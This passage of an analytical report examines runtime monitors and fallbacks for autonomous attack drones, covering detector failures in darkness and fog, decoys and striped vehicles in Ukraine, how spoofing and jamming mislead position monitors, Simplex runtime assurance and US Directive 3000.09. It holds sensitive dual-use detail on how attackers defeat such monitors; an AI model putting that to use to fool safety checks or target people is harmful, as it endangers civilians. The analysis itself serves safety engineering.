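Suppose a photograph of a truck produces raw scores of 6 for "truck", 2 for "tank" and 1 for "car". The confidence in "truck" is 403 ÷ (403 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 98 percent. The software has no "haystack" class, so it scores a photograph of a haystack on the same three classes, perhaps as 3, 0 and −1. All three scores are lower, but the confidence in "truck" is still 94 percent because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

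Engineers can calibrate target recognition scores so that about 90 percent of results scored at 0.9 are correct. This holds for pictures like those they used for calibration. In fog, far fewer results with that score may be correct.

Software that has to find objects in a larger picture discards every candidate that scores below a threshold, so when it misses a person, the output contains no low score to raise suspicion. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the thresholds using clear pictures and left them unchanged, as a user in the field would have to. When they reduced the light to about a twenty-second of its original level, roughly a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either image collection. In 300 real night photographs from drones, only 2 of 759 people were found.

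The software then detects nobody, whether the street is empty or crowded. Missing people is the more dangerous error for a weapon, because a check for civilians passes when the software finds none. A brightness check would catch this only if somebody had measured how dark it must be before the detector starts to fail and set the limit there. Training on milder darkness raised the share of people found in the artificially darkened pictures by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to the real night photographs.

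### Comparing pictures with the training data

Out-of-distribution detection measures how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. In a simple version, engineers calculate properties such as brightness for every training picture and fit a curve to the values. They then choose cut-offs that exclude, for example, the most extreme 1 percent. In flight, the software flags any picture with a value beyond a cut-off.

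A familiar picture can still come from outside the operating envelope. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that only 64 percent of the training pictures in a public collection of runway images fell inside their specified approach corridor. They removed the rest before training a network to find runways.

They then tested a monitor based on DLR's four image properties on 2,212 artificial pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen. They also made 15 degraded versions of the set by adding excess brightness, defocus, frosted blur, fog and sensor noise at three strengths each. They counted a picture as an error if the network missed the runway, marked it inaccurately or marked something else. The table shows some of their results, converted into shares of the pictures with errors and of those without.

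| Condition | Pictures with an error | Errors the monitor caught | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added degradation | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 73% |
| Medium defocus | 42% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the monitor rejected correct results about as often as wrong ones, so discarding the same number of pictures at random would have caught about as many errors. It correctly detected heavy fog but could not separate the foggy pictures the network got wrong from those it got right. Medium frosted blur is the most worrying case, because it nearly doubled the network's errors and the monitor caught few of them.

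Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates because such degradation is relatively rare in practice. That is reasonable for an airliner, but smoke, dust and winter fog are common near a front line. A monitor that rejects 94 percent of correct results in those conditions would often leave the weapon unusable, and operators would be tempted to loosen the limits.

The researchers also tested a monitor that, during training, records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections, groups them and stores the range of each group. It flags any later detection whose values fall outside all the stored ranges. On pictures without added degradation, it also caught 20 percent of the errors, but rejected only 8 percent of the correct results. Under heavy sensor noise, it caught just 6 percent of the errors, presumably in part because the monitor has nothing to examine when the network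 finds no runway.

A third monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation. Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of the errors on the pictures without added degradation, but they also rejected 39 percent of the correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical systems.

More varied test pictures would help engineers set the limits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that several collections used to test drone detection contain only clear weather, even in their night recordings. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial pictures in six kinds of weather.

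### Comparing sensors and successive frames

A second sensor can expose errors that the camera's own software cannot detect. If an infrared camera shows three warm bodies where the daylight camera shows an empty road, at least one of the images is wrong. To find such a mismatch, the software has to align the two images and then check whether each object in one also appears in the other.

Comparing two sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses one person in ten, both miss the same person only once in a hundred. If thick fog causes the misses in both, the rate may stay close to one in ten. Many cheap drones have only one camera, so they can't make this comparison. Their software can still compare how well the camera works for different tasks. If it suddenly stops matching the ground to its map, the lens may be dirty, though the terrain may also have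 changed. According to Fakti.bg's *„Флеш“*, published information on the Russian systems does not give the accuracy of this matching in cloud or poor visibility.

The drone can check its target recognition by comparing frames, because real objects do not appear, vanish or change type from one frame to the next. If the software labels an object a truck, then a tank, then a truck again, it has probably made a recognition error. The target should also grow steadily in the picture as the drone approaches.

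Repeated looks quickly reduce random mistakes. DLR's network missed 13 percent of the mannequins within the limits, and three independent looks would reduce that to 0.2 percent. But successive frames are far from independent, since a person hidden by darkness in one is usually hidden in the next. The DLR team suggested that an aircraft could hover over a landing site for a few seconds to look again, but a drone in a terminal dive cannot pause to do this.

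### How conditions change the value of a silent monitor

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 95 percent of flights outside the operating envelope and in 5 percent of those inside it. How far anyone can trust its result also depends on the share of flights that are outside. The table compares 10,000 flights in calm conditions, where 2 percent are outside, with 10,000 in contested conditions, where 40 percent are.

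| | 2% of flights outside | 40% of flights outside |
|---|---|---|
| Flights outside the envelope | 200 | 4,000 |
| True alarms | 190 | 3,800 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| Flights inside the envelope | 9,800 | 6,000 |
| False alarms | 490 | 300 |
| Correctly silent | 9,310 | 5,700 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 190 ÷ 680 = **28%** | 3,800 ÷ 4,100 = **93%** |
| Share of silent flights that are outside | 10 ÷ 9,320 = **0.1%** | 200 ÷ 5,900 = **3.4%** |

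A weapon continues its attack when the monitor gives no warning, so the last row matters most. The risk that something is wrong when the monitor gives no warning rises about thirtyfold, although the monitor works exactly as well as before.

The monitor would probably work less well in practice, because the 95 percent figure comes from the kinds of failure the testers tried, and the frosted blur results show how far detection can fall for another kind. If the monitor caught only 70 percent of the cases in contested conditions, it would miss 1,200 of the 4,000 flights outside the envelope, and those 1,200 would make up 17 percent of the 6,900 silent flights. A monitor validated in calm conditions therefore gives weaker assurance in contested ones, because more flights are outside the envelope and it may miss a larger share of them.

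Alarms also become more reliable as conditions worsen. A unit that trains in calm conditions gets more than two false alarms for every true one, and may loosen the limits or switch the monitor off. It might then move to a front where nearly all the alarms would have been correct.

Testers can measure detection and false alarm rates separately for conditions such as smoke, darkness and snow. The share of flights that will fall outside the weapon's operating limits depends on the season, the place and the enemy, so testers cannot measure it. An enemy who learns which conditions defeat the camera can create more of them.

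### Decoys and recognition errors in Ukraine

Both armies use decoys on a large scale. More than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are dummies, according to a BBC report cited by an American magazine and then by Focus.ua's *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025). If that is right, software that recognised the shape of such a weapon perfectly would still mistake a dummy for a real one more than half the time, unless it could also detect dummies or the enemy placed them where it did not look.

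Pavlo Narozhnyi, whose organisation supplies the Ukrainian army with dummy M777 howitzers, said that each dummy costs $500 and on average uses up three or four Russian Lancets worth $35,000 to $40,000 each (UNIAN's *ВСУ уничтожили вражеский Су-34 с помощью макета-приманки системы Patriot*). This is a supplier's claim about his own product. He also said that, from the air, it is practically impossible to tell a dummy from a real gun. Lancet operators normally watch the video themselves, so if he is right, the dummies deceive people as well as software.

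Comparing sensors may not expose a decoy either. *Война муляжей* (2025), from the Russian outlet Gazeta.Ru, reports that some inflatable tanks contain heaters that imitate a running engine and some dummies carry radio emitters. A decoy with both can produce matching readings on a daylight camera, an infrared camera and a radio receiver.

Photographs and a short video that appeared in November 2026 show fake Russian firing positions beside roads in occupied Ukraine. Pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns imitate the mobile groups that protect supply routes from drones. DLR chose mannequins for its flights because they look very similar to people in aerial pictures, which would also make them good decoys.

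The Ukrainian analysts who published the footage thought the decoy positions were probably meant for drones that find targets by themselves, but Focus.ua's *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* (2026) notes that their source did not state the purpose. A pro-war Russian channel said it was too early to judge how well the decoys worked, according to The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026). UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* also found no reliable data on their effect.

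In June 2026, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported on Russian vehicles with bold stripes. Unlike dummies, these are real vehicles, with a pattern meant to confuse recognition software. Two outside experts thought this might work. One of them, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, is among the sources of Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*, which adds that developers could train the software on new patterns. Whole-picture measures such as brightness would probably not reveal the stripes, because a vehicle fills only a small part of the frame. A spokesperson for the government accelerator Brave1 said that a human approves every Ukrainian attack. That helps more against stripes than against a convincing dummy, because a person can still recognize a striped vehicle.

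Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the module maker The Fourth Law, told LB.ua that decoys are useful but not a complete solution, because developers can retrain a model fairly quickly. He also said that good systems detect objects much better than people do. He gave no test results to support either claim. Retraining also complicates the self-check, because earlier test results may no longer apply to the changed software.

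Mistaking civilians for a target is far worse than hitting a dummy, which mostly wastes a munition unless civilians are nearby. Neither side appears to have published how often its software makes this mistake. The best-documented case is the Russian Molniya strike on a petrol station. LB.ua reports that it killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, but Savanevskyi, speaking in October, said the Molniya strike he described had happened only a few weeks earlier.

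When asked about Russian hits on civilians, Savanevskyi said that the Russians did not care and that the system had learned to hit any moving object. This fits poorly with the code reportedly found on the Molniya, which listed particular types of target. But if he is right, the software did not misrecognise anything. The camera could have been working and the picture ordinary, in which case checks on them would not have raised an alarm.

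## What an on-board monitor can conclude from unreliable inputs

A runtime monitor uses readings from the clock, the navigation sensors and the camera to decide whether the weapon is still inside its operating envelope. When some readings are missing or false, a single best estimate can be badly wrong, so it is safer for the monitor to consider every situation consistent with the readings.

### Inside, outside and cannot tell

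For an area limit, the possible situations are all the positions within the error bound around the computed position. If they all lie in the permitted area, the verdict is "inside". If none do, the verdict is "outside". If only some do, the monitor cannot reach either verdict.

In the earlier example, the weapon is circling 3 km inside its boundary under jamming. After 400 seconds, it may be up to 800 m from its computed position. The disc of possible positions lies entirely within the permitted area, so the monitor's verdict is still "inside". At 775 seconds, the disc reaches the boundary and the verdict changes to "cannot tell".

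More information can shrink the set of possible positions. If the boundary follows a coast and the camera shows land below, the monitor can discard every position over the sea. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a general method for this. Its monitor treats a missing or imprecise reading as an unknown in a formula and solves the formula again as new readings arrive. Assumptions about the system rule out some of the solutions, which makes the verdict more precise. But a false assumption can rule out the true solution, for example if the camera software mistakes a mudflat for dry land.

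Sometimes the readings are inconsistent, for example when the satellite receiver reports a position 5 km from anywhere the inertial sensors allow. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) defines a separate verdict for this case, which can replace an earlier "true" or "false". On a weapon, this verdict would mean that a sensor is faulty or an error bound is too small, so any "inside" verdict the monitor had just computed from the same inputs would also be in doubt. Waiting for a more precise reading may resolve an ordinary "cannot tell", but it doesn't correct a false assumption about the sensors.

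An envelope has several limits, so the monitor also has to combine the results of checking each one. It can report "outside" if it establishes that the weapon has broken any limit, but "inside" only if it establishes that the weapon meets them all. Otherwise, it cannot tell. A single limit that no sensor can measure, such as the absence of civilians, would therefore prevent the monitor from ever reporting "inside". If designers leave that limit out, "inside" means only that the weapon meets the remaining ones.

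The verdict also covers only the flight so far. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that verdicts can be inconclusive in general because a monitor can examine only the finished part of a run. A drone locked onto a truck may be inside its area now and still follow the truck across the boundary before impact.

### Jamming enlarges the set and spoofing moves it

Jamming removes measurements, so the set of possible positions grows and the monitor's verdict changes from "inside" to "cannot tell". This makes the monitor less useful, but its verdicts remain correct as long as the error bound is sound.

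Undetected spoofing leaves the set of possible positions small but puts it in the wrong place. If the whole set lies in the permitted area, the monitor reports "inside" with the same confidence as it would without interference, even when the weapon is outside.

To keep the true position in the set, the monitor has to allow for false data before it has detected any. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does this for sensors tracking an unknown drone near a no-fly zone. An attacker can shift one stream of position measurements by up to a known distance. A second stream is noisier and arrives less often, but the attacker cannot alter it. The monitor finds every shift compatible with the protected data, computes for each one the probability that the drone is in or too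 near the zone, and reports the highest. If no shift is compatible, it reports a probability of 1.

They compared this monitor with one that allowed for false data only after an alarm. In simulated attacks, the alarm-only version understated the risk in 28 percent of the assessments made without an alarm, and the new one did so in 0.0055 percent. Those figures count even tiny understatements. In a separate test with four layouts of no-fly zones, the alarm-only version understated the risk by more than one percentage point in 2.2 percent of assessments, while the new monitor never did so by that much.

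The test arena was only 2 m wide, and the attacker could shift a measurement by at most 18 mm. A satellite spoofer has no such fixed limit. A weapon's monitor would have to derive a limit from its inertial sensors, and that limit grows as the sensors drift.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

A monitor's conclusion matters only if it can change what the weapon does. Engineers usually arrange this through runtime assurance, whose best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a current version with a high-performance learned controller, a runtime monitor, a simpler verified controller, and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. The learned controller flies the aircraft until the monitor reports a problem, and then the verified controller takes over.

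Runtime assurance is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller. Developers could retrain it to recognise new decoys, for example, without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this holds. One condition is that the learned software cannot bypass the switch, so on a weapon it must not be able to steer or set off the warhead through any other connection.

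Repeated attempts can also undermine the promise. Suppose a monitor wrongly passes 5 percent of unsuitable targets, and a searching drone proposes one candidate after another until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten unsuitable candidates is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

If the monitor has a 5 percent chance of error on each candidate action, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among fifty candidates is 92 percent. The 5 percent rate therefore greatly understates the risk of the whole search. Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor fix the complete set of permissible actions before the software chooses, and limit the probability that this set contains any bad action.

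The switch to the verified controller must also happen early enough for that controller to keep the weapon inside its boundary. A drone flying straight at its boundary at 180 km/h needs about 440 m to turn parallel to it when banking at 30 degrees. If it starts the turn 200 m from the boundary, it will cross it. The monitor therefore has to keep the weapon at least 440 m plus the error bound from the boundary. In the earlier example, this moves the switch from 775 to 715 seconds after the jamming starts.

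The US Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for tests of autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can force a system into a fail-safe condition. The guidebook also calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge".

All of this assumes that the monitor can measure the system's state, such as its position and speed, because that state determines when the monitor hands over to the verified controller, which is no help if the handover never happens. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, mention sensor spoofing as one reason to monitor a patrolling robot, but their guarantee assumes that the monitor receives the robot's position. With their method, the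 check itself needs little computation, so the harder problem on a jammed weapon is obtaining the position. In a small example, computing one safe set for two patrol zones together took 3,319 seconds, while computing a separate set for each took less than six seconds in total.

### When a switching test can work under attack

Suppose two positions, one inside the area and one outside, produce exactly the same readings. Whatever the monitor does in one case, it will do equally often in the other. Wan and colleagues express the consequence as an inequality:

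a + b + δ ≥ 1

Here a is the probability that the monitor permits the action when it should refuse, and b is the probability that it refuses when it should permit. The term δ measures how much the readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they can always be told apart. If δ is 0 and a commander accepts a 1 percent risk of a wrong permission, the monitor must refuse at least 99 percent of the time when the weapon is inside its limits. If δ is 0.5, it must still refuse at least 49 percent of the time. Better software cannot remove this trade-off without another measurement.

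In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out when an attacker can create such look-alike situations. He studies mobile phone networks, where a learned controller moves traffic between radio cells and a monitor switches to a verified controller before a cell overloads. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own, and others from counters inside the base station, which he assumes no outsider can falsify.

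If an attacker can falsify q measurements, the monitor can keep the network safe without needless switching only if the measurements still determine the state after any 2q of them are removed. The threshold is 2q because if only 2q measurements distinguish two states, the attacker can falsify half of them, and the monitor cannot tell which half is genuine. For example, a monitor with three position sources can tolerate one false source, but a monitor with two cannot determine which is wrong when they disagree.

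The proof assumes noiseless measurements, a linear model, a fixed set of falsified channels, and an attacker who can push the system into the hidden state.

Jamming is easier to tolerate than spoofing because the monitor registers that a source is missing. If every source gives the position directly, the number needed is

sources needed = jammed sources + 2 × spoofed sources + 1

A monitor with five sources can tolerate four being jammed or two being spoofed. Losing a source also leaves it less able to tolerate false data from the others. For example, a drone with satellite, inertial and camera positions can tolerate one false source, but if smoke blocks the camera's view, it has only two sources left and cannot tolerate either being false.

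Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with eight measurements, a system that can tolerate one falsified measurement. He then let an attacker falsify two and compared five ways a monitor could use the readings. A value of 1 marks an overloaded cell.

| What the monitor does | Switch to the verified controller | Highest value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one possible state, which the attacker can choose | Never | 52.9 |
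| Fits one best estimate to all readings | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches once the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches once the worst possible state nears the limit | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| As above, but with an out-of-date estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

Using the worst possible state prevented an overload and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than switching at the first disagreement. Using the best estimate also happened to prevent an overload in this attack, but it came closer to the limit and has no guarantee. The last row shows a risk for map matching, which can take minutes to settle on a position, so the monitor has to project that position forward to the present before testing it against a boundary.

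A monitor that assumes the worst possible state stays safe even when an attacker falsifies too many measurements, provided the set of possible states still contains the true one. However, it loses availability, because the set grows until the monitor switches when nothing is wrong. Al-Eryani concludes that a capable attacker can then force the switch at will. A cautious monitor on a weapon therefore gives the enemy a way to stop attacks by interfering with the weapon's sensors.

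The monitor needs less information if the limit concerns only part of the state. In the same network, it could tolerate three falsified measurements instead of one when the limit applied to the total load. A limit on total load raised this number in 78 percent of 32 simulated networks, but never in those where the cells formed a one-way chain. A weapon whose only nearby boundary runs east to west could benefit similarly, since it needs to establish only its north–south position.

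The argument about look-alike situations applies to any sensor, including those on weapons, but the numbers do not carry over. They come from simulations of small networks in a single-author preprint. Aircraft navigation is not linear, and an enemy can change which sensors it attacks during a flight.

### Small drones with a bounded satellite error

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a worst-case approach on simulated delivery drones, which are closer to a weapon. About 65 drones flew at a time, on crossing and merging routes. Every second, a learned controller on each drone chose to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Zongo and Wei counted a near collision whenever two drones came within 100 m of each other.

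At full strength, the simulated interference shifted each position coordinate by up to 60 metres and the speed by up to 2 metres per second, in whatever way best hid the danger. The drones' headings remained correct because they came from magnetometers and inertial sensors. Zongo and Wei compared two filters that both began by computing the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings.

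One filter checked the controller's actions. It computed a safety margin from the distance d between two drones in metres and the rate r at which that distance was growing:

margin = d² − 100² + α × d × r

The filter overrode the action if the predicted margin for the next second was less than 80 percent of the current one. The designer chooses α, which sets how much the closing speed affects the margin. For two drones 150 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, the margin is −2,500 if α is 5 seconds and +9,500 if α is 1 second.

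The other filter corrected the controller's input rather than its actions. It moved the drones closer together in the data, by up to 84 m at the best setting, so the controller responded as if the situation were more dangerous.

Filtering the actions brought no measurable improvement, and with α at 20 seconds it did worse than no filter. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the rule looking only one second ahead and disrupting manoeuvres that the controller had learned to carry out over several steps. Correcting the input cut near collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per run. Without interference, however, near collisions rose with the correction from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. That is an increase from two to eight over 100 runs, which could be chance, though needless caution is a plausible cause.

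The filter's assumed error also had to be roughly right. Allowing for only a tenth of the maximum error gave little protection against moderate or strong interference, while allowing for the full error caused extra near collisions in normal conditions.

The useful result for weapons is that adding a simple, trustworthy rule to a learned controller does not automatically make it safer. The 90 percent reduction is much harder to transfer to weapons, because civil drones broadcast their positions to one another and can usually slow down safely. The 60-metre bound is also small for a battlefield. The position error from the accelerometer in the earlier example can exceed it after 110 seconds of dead reckoning, and the spoofed satellite positions in the Norwegian field test had a median error of 170 m. The bound also has no obvious equivalent for target recognition, since nobody can compute the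 worst-case scene behind the smoke in a camera image.

### When two checks fail together

Designers can add a second check to catch what the first one misses. If two checks each miss 1 case in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same case only once in 10,000. Now suppose that a common cause defeats both checks in 1 case in 200, and that they fail independently in the rest:

1/200 + (199/200 × 1/10,000) = 0.0051, or about 1 in 196

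The pair of checks fails about 50 times as often as the independent calculation suggested, and is only twice as reliable as a single check. Making each check ten times more reliable would still leave the pair's failure rate at about 1 in 200. Halving the rate of common-cause failures would reduce it to about 1 in 385.

Designers can easily build in common causes of failure by accident. The German air taxi monitor relied on satellite navigation for two of its checks, and some drones rely on one camera for both navigation and target recognition. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a Simplex design does not by itself make its parts independent. Engineers still have to look for shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and timing.

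Shared data can also be a common cause of failure. In one of the simulated tests by Yan and colleagues, the range of shifts that their monitor considered contained the true shift more than 99 percent of the time when its predictions used only protected measurements, but only 53 percent of the time when they also used falsified ones. A weapon that continually corrects its inertial position with satellite data has the same weakness.

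The rate of 1 in 200 is only an illustration, and an enemy who discovers the common cause can raise it.

### Whether the monitor needs its own monitor

A monitor's inputs may be false, and adding more monitors to check them does not help if every layer uses the same inputs. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed. The monitor caught a single agent that disagreed with the rest, whose score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. But when he falsified the measurements behind the reports, the agents still agreed well enough that no score fell below 0.48, while the network reached 35 times its overload limit. Comparing the distances between drones misses a uniform shift of the whole swarm for the same reason.

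A physical measurement can end the regress if the enemy cannot alter it and engineers have bounded its error in tests. A quartz clock needs no monitor in flight because its error depends on its crystal and temperature, not on anything the enemy transmits. In Al-Eryani's network, the trusted counters were references of this kind. Increasing their number from two to three raised the number of falsified phone measurements the monitor could tolerate from one to all six, because three counters could determine the state without the phones.

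The table lists how the main references on a weapon hold up under heavy interference.

| Reference | Effect of heavy interference | What it can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clock that does not take its time from satellites | None | Whether the time limit has passed |
| Accelerometers and gyroscopes | None from ordinary radio jamming | Area, until the error bound reaches the boundary |
| Barometer | None, though changing weather shifts it | Approximate height above sea level |
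| Magnetometer | Little, though the weapon's own motors disturb it | Heading, and position where a good magnetic map exists |
| Camera | None from radio jamming, but smoke, darkness and decoys affect it | Position over recognisable ground; target type only in part |
| Satellite navigation and phone masts | Loss or falsification | Nothing reliable |

Even the best inputs are known to be reliable only under conditions that engineers have tested. Researchers have disturbed inertial sensors with sound at the right frequency, for example. Checking one input against another therefore eventually relies on test evidence, which can be good but is never complete.

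For the target, no comparable reference exists, because daylight and infrared cameras both record only an appearance that a decoy can imitate.

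## What the weapon should do when it cannot tell

An aircraft in flight has to do something even when its monitor cannot tell whether the aircraft is within its limits. This planned response is called a fallback. Cars and civil drones have well-tested fallbacks, but these depend on having somewhere to stop and on nobody wanting to trigger them.

### Fallbacks in civil machines

After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automated car is in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. A stationary car can still cause a collision, but normally a less serious one than a car that keeps driving with a failed sensor.

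Civil drones follow a lost-link procedure when radio contact ends. A typical small drone hovers for a few seconds in case the signal returns, then climbs above nearby obstacles and flies back to where it took off. Some land on the spot instead. The operator chooses the procedure before take-off, so people on the ground can know roughly where the drone will go.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "minimum risk strategy" because the right response depends on how the machine left its operating domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise. A car caught in extreme weather cannot change it, so it needs another way to reduce the risk. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at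 the Earth and listens for commands.

The satellite's safe mode works without a link, as a jammed weapon's would have to. But the satellite's mode is designed to preserve the satellite, and preserving a weapon can increase the danger to people, for example if the weapon flies home over a town with a live warhead.

An armed aircraft may have no harmless state. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs out, while a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, and both eventually come down. Even if the warhead does not explode, a 10 kg drone that hits the ground at 180 km/h has as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car at 18 km/h. If the drone lands gently, somebody may find the warhead and pick it up.

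The choice of fallback also moves the risk from one group to another. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are not the passengers and other road users who bear it. When a weapon breaks off an attack, people near the target may be safer, but people under its route home or around the crash site are in more danger.

### Six possible fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | Danger to people below | Military cost |
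|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | A link in both directions, current video and time for an answer | Low while the weapon waits | Delay |
| Return | A position or at least a heading, and enough fuel | An armed weapon flies over more ground, including its own side's | Shorter range and a lost attack, but the weapon may survive |
| Circle until signals recover | Fuel, and a position error that stays small | Low at first, then rising as the weapon drifts | Delay and exposure to air defences |
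| Disarm and crash | A fuze that can return to a safe state | Impact, fire and explosive left on the ground | A lost weapon that the enemy may recover |
| Self-destruct | No outside signal, but position and height to do it safely | Blast and falling fragments | A lost weapon, but less for the enemy to recover |
| Continue on the last human authorisation | A camera that still tracks the approved target | High if the target or its surroundings have changed | None in that attack |

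Asking the operator is the best fallback when it works, because he can recognise things the software cannot. But jamming may already have cut the link, so the designers also have to specify what the weapon does if no answer arrives. If it continues, the lack of an answer has the same effect as approval.

The operator also needs time to take control. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over from an autonomous car needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily. A similar delay would take up more than half of a one-minute approach after target lock. A pilot who has watched the whole approach would probably react much faster, but one who supervises ten drones may not.

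Returning requires navigation, which jamming may also have disrupted. A compass is enough to turn the drone around and fly it out of a small jammed area, but not to bring it to a particular landing site after a long flight. Spoofing is more dangerous because it may lead the drone to the wrong place. The drone might then cross a border, as Ukrainian drones did near the Baltic in 2026 for reasons that are still disputed. Returning also halves the range. A drone that can fly 40 km on one battery can only attack targets within 20 km if it must come back.

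Circling helps with short interruptions, such as when a hill blocks the link. It is less useful when satellite navigation is jammed, because the position error grows while the weapon waits. The weapon in the earlier example can no longer confirm that it is inside its area after about 13 minutes.

At the edge of a jammed area, the monitor's output may also switch back and forth between "inside" and "cannot tell". Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating a machine as outside its domain for a minimum period when this happens. A weapon, for example, could be required to get consistent readings for several seconds before it resumes an attack.

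Disarming prevents an intended explosion only if the fuze can still be made safe, and some fuzes cannot be made safe once armed. Diplomats in Geneva have also discussed self-deactivation as a safeguard, but a deactivated warhead still contains explosive. Self-destruction leaves less behind when it works. If the mechanism failed once in 20 attempts, 1,000 aborted attacks would leave 50 possibly live warheads on the ground. The Blaze interceptor destroys itself when it loses its link, but it meets its targets in the air, where the explosion is further from people.

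Continuing the attack needs the fewest measurements because it relies on a check the operator has already made. The risk depends largely on how long ago he made it. If he locked onto a lone vehicle in a field, his judgement is probably still sound ten seconds later, but after ten minutes the vehicle may be in a village.

Interference can therefore disable the weapon's fallbacks as well as the check itself. Asking an operator requires the communications link, returning requires a position fix, and circling only makes sense if the link or the fix is likely to recover. Under complete jamming, the weapon can only disarm, self-destruct or continue, and none of these can be undone. A sensible design would try the reversible fallbacks first and use an irreversible one only if they fail.

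The weapon also has to head for its crash site early enough to find it. Suppose its planners choose an empty field with a radius of 400 metres. With the accelerometer error from the earlier example, the position error reaches 400 metres after 283 seconds. The weapon can confirm for 13 minutes that it is inside its permitted area, but it has to reach the field in less than five. If it waits until the area check fails, it may miss the field.

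### The lost-communications rule in US policy

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applied to semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon was not allowed to "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not previously selected.

This rule restricted which targets the weapon could attack, but did not require it to stop. A drone that had locked onto a target could finish its attack after losing the link, because a person had already picked the target. A drone that responded to jamming by searching for its own target would have broken the rule. In Osborne and Hawkins's terms, losing communications put the weapon in a reduced domain, where it could attack only targets that had already been selected.

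The 2023 directive does not contain this sentence. Much of its effect survives in other provisions:

- By the glossary's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only operator-selected targets, and selecting a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not enough.
- Paragraph 1.2.d.(1) exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. A drone designed to start its own search when the link fails has such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval.
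- The duty to break off or ask the operator remains in paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b). The 2012 version covered only the time frame, and the 2023 version added geographic area and other constraints.

The 2012 rule also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside it. Under both versions, a drone that selects new targets after losing its link would normally need senior review.

The main loss in the 2023 text is an explicit design requirement for when communications fail. The 2012 sentence covered what the weapon does, while the 2023 definition covers what its developers intend it to do. Suppose a software fault makes a drone switch its target to another vehicle when it loses its communications link. The 2012 sentence addressed this behaviour directly. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense addresses it through the general duty to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming and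 degraded communications. The wording on assurance is also weaker. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" the specified results, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" in them.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, also concluded that it did not radically change the original policy. Both were judging the directive as a whole, and a revision can be minor overall and still remove one specific safeguard.

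The revision also exempted autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend unmanned vehicles against equipment, such as incoming drones, and an operator supervises them. This makes lost links more important, because the operator will often be some distance away and depend on a radio link. The definition of such a weapon requires that the operator can stop an engagement even after a failure, including one caused by jamming. On a strict reading, a weapon that carried on without its operator would not qualify, but the directive does not state this explicitly.

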